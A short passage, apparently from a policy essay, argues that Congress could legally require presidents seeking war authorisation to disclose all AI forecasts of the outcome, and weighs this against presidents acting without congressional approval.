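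Procedures can't bind a leader who has the power to cancel them, and Biden's framework lasted less than two years before Trump rescinded it. Congress could pass a law requiring any president who asks it to authorise a war to hand over every AI forecast of the result, including unfavourable ones. A later president could not cancel the law by memorandum. But presidents have often used force without asking Congress, as Obama did in Libya in 2011, so the law would mainly affect presidents who need Congress's votes. If Rovner is right about when leaders politicise intelligence, those presidents also have the strongest reasons to distort a forecast.
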